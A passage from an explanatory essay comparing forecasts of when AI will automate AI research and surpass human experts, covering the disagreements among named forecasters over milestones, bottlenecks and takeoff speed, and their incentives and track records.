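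Cotra's dates span about eight years, although they all come from one person's view of how AI will develop. In Planned Obsolescence, she explains that AI could first take over research and then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Progress in AI production (everything from mines to chip factories and power stations) would then depend mainly on how fast AI could be put to work there and given robots. Supremacy in production would come well after bare self-sufficiency. She defines it far more extremely than most people define AGI, as the point when people would be worse than useless at any physical project with a measurable result.

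If an intelligence explosion would quickly lead to full automation, Erdil's two forecasts together imply that the chance of full automation is roughly 10% a year until the end of 2028, but only about 4% a year from then until 2040. His median is therefore consistent with the view that a lot could happen before the late 2030s.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel's forecast has changed more than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027.

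Patel used to think that human researchers would need years to get models to learn on the job. He now expects AI research to be automated first, and the automated researchers to solve the problem. He still does not think models can learn this way, and in a follow-up discussion he said that they remain worse than people at almost everything.

His evidence included METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February. But AI's progress in mathematics seems to have influenced him most. He recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

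The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that works. His example is the transformer. Researchers had identified its central technique, attention, before the design was published in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. A system that tirelessly combined known ideas might find many such improvements.

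This is a good argument that AI can contribute a lot to AI research without deep new theories. It is a weaker argument about how fast that research would go, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method at full scale may take a large share of a company's chips.

Another critic told Patel that most of the work lies in defining good measures of progress and producing the data to improve on them. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which requires no expertise in medicine or law. That supports his case for pretraining, though it does not show that professionals are unnecessary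 in later training, where models practise professional work.

### What people still disagree about

Forecasts are much closer together when they predict the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the speed-up that METR's report implied for November had a less than 4% chance. If METR's estimate is too high, much of the group's change of mind was a mistake.

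Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will have good enough research judgement. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is similar to Cotra's parity threshold but stricter, because it compares AI with the best researchers in the world. Her April forecast put parity around 2030, about three years later than the AI Futures Project's November date for the harder milestone. New evidence explains some of the difference. In November Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%.

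Even when a milestone is defined precisely, forecasters must still judge what level of measured ability would meet it. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he lowered the time horizon he thought it would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project has attributed part of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and a colleague over this milestone to a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

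Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about bottlenecks. They discussed whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that such self-improvement will produce about ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In the earlier model's terms, Kokotajlo must expect either that returns to research effort are high and do not fall quickly, or that AI labour can replace experiments fairly easily. The historical estimates are too uncertain to rule out either view.

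A third dispute concerns learning. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. Progress in other fields may need data that can only come from those fields. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear quickly once research accelerates.

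Suppose two people both give a 60% chance that AI will automate its own research by mid-2027. One gives a 70% chance that it would then surpass experts in every field within six months, and the other gives 10%. If we ignore other routes to that milestone, their forecasts for reaching it by the end of 2027 are 42% and 6%. They could agree on every number in METR's report and still disagree this much. A test of how well an AI specialised in research learns unrelated jobs might narrow their disagreement, but better evidence about Anthropic's research would not.

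People who agree on when such AI will exist can also disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To expose the disagreement, she asks them to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each year. Someone who answers "two" expects experiments and construction to remain slow, while someone who answers "a hundred" thinks AI would find ways around most of the delays.

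### Forecasters' interests and records

Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work for Google, which could benefit if investors and recruits believe that AGI is near. But Erdil is among the more cautious forecasters in the table, so a shared employer does not determine their answers. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. Its members also became known for a scenario set in 2027, though Kokotajlo later departed from it, giving a median of late 2029 for automated coding.

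A company that chooses the definition of AGI has more influence over whether its own forecast appears to come true. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say AGI has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A forecast is more informative if someone with no stake in the result can check it, as with a bet on named tasks.

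Forecasters with a stake in early dates have nevertheless done fairly well recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Dismissing their forecasts as hype would have led to worse predictions. But 18 months is a short record, and an error that looks small over six months could matter much more over longer periods. If Hassabis's two to three years also took up to three times as long, AGI as he defines it could arrive as late as 2035.
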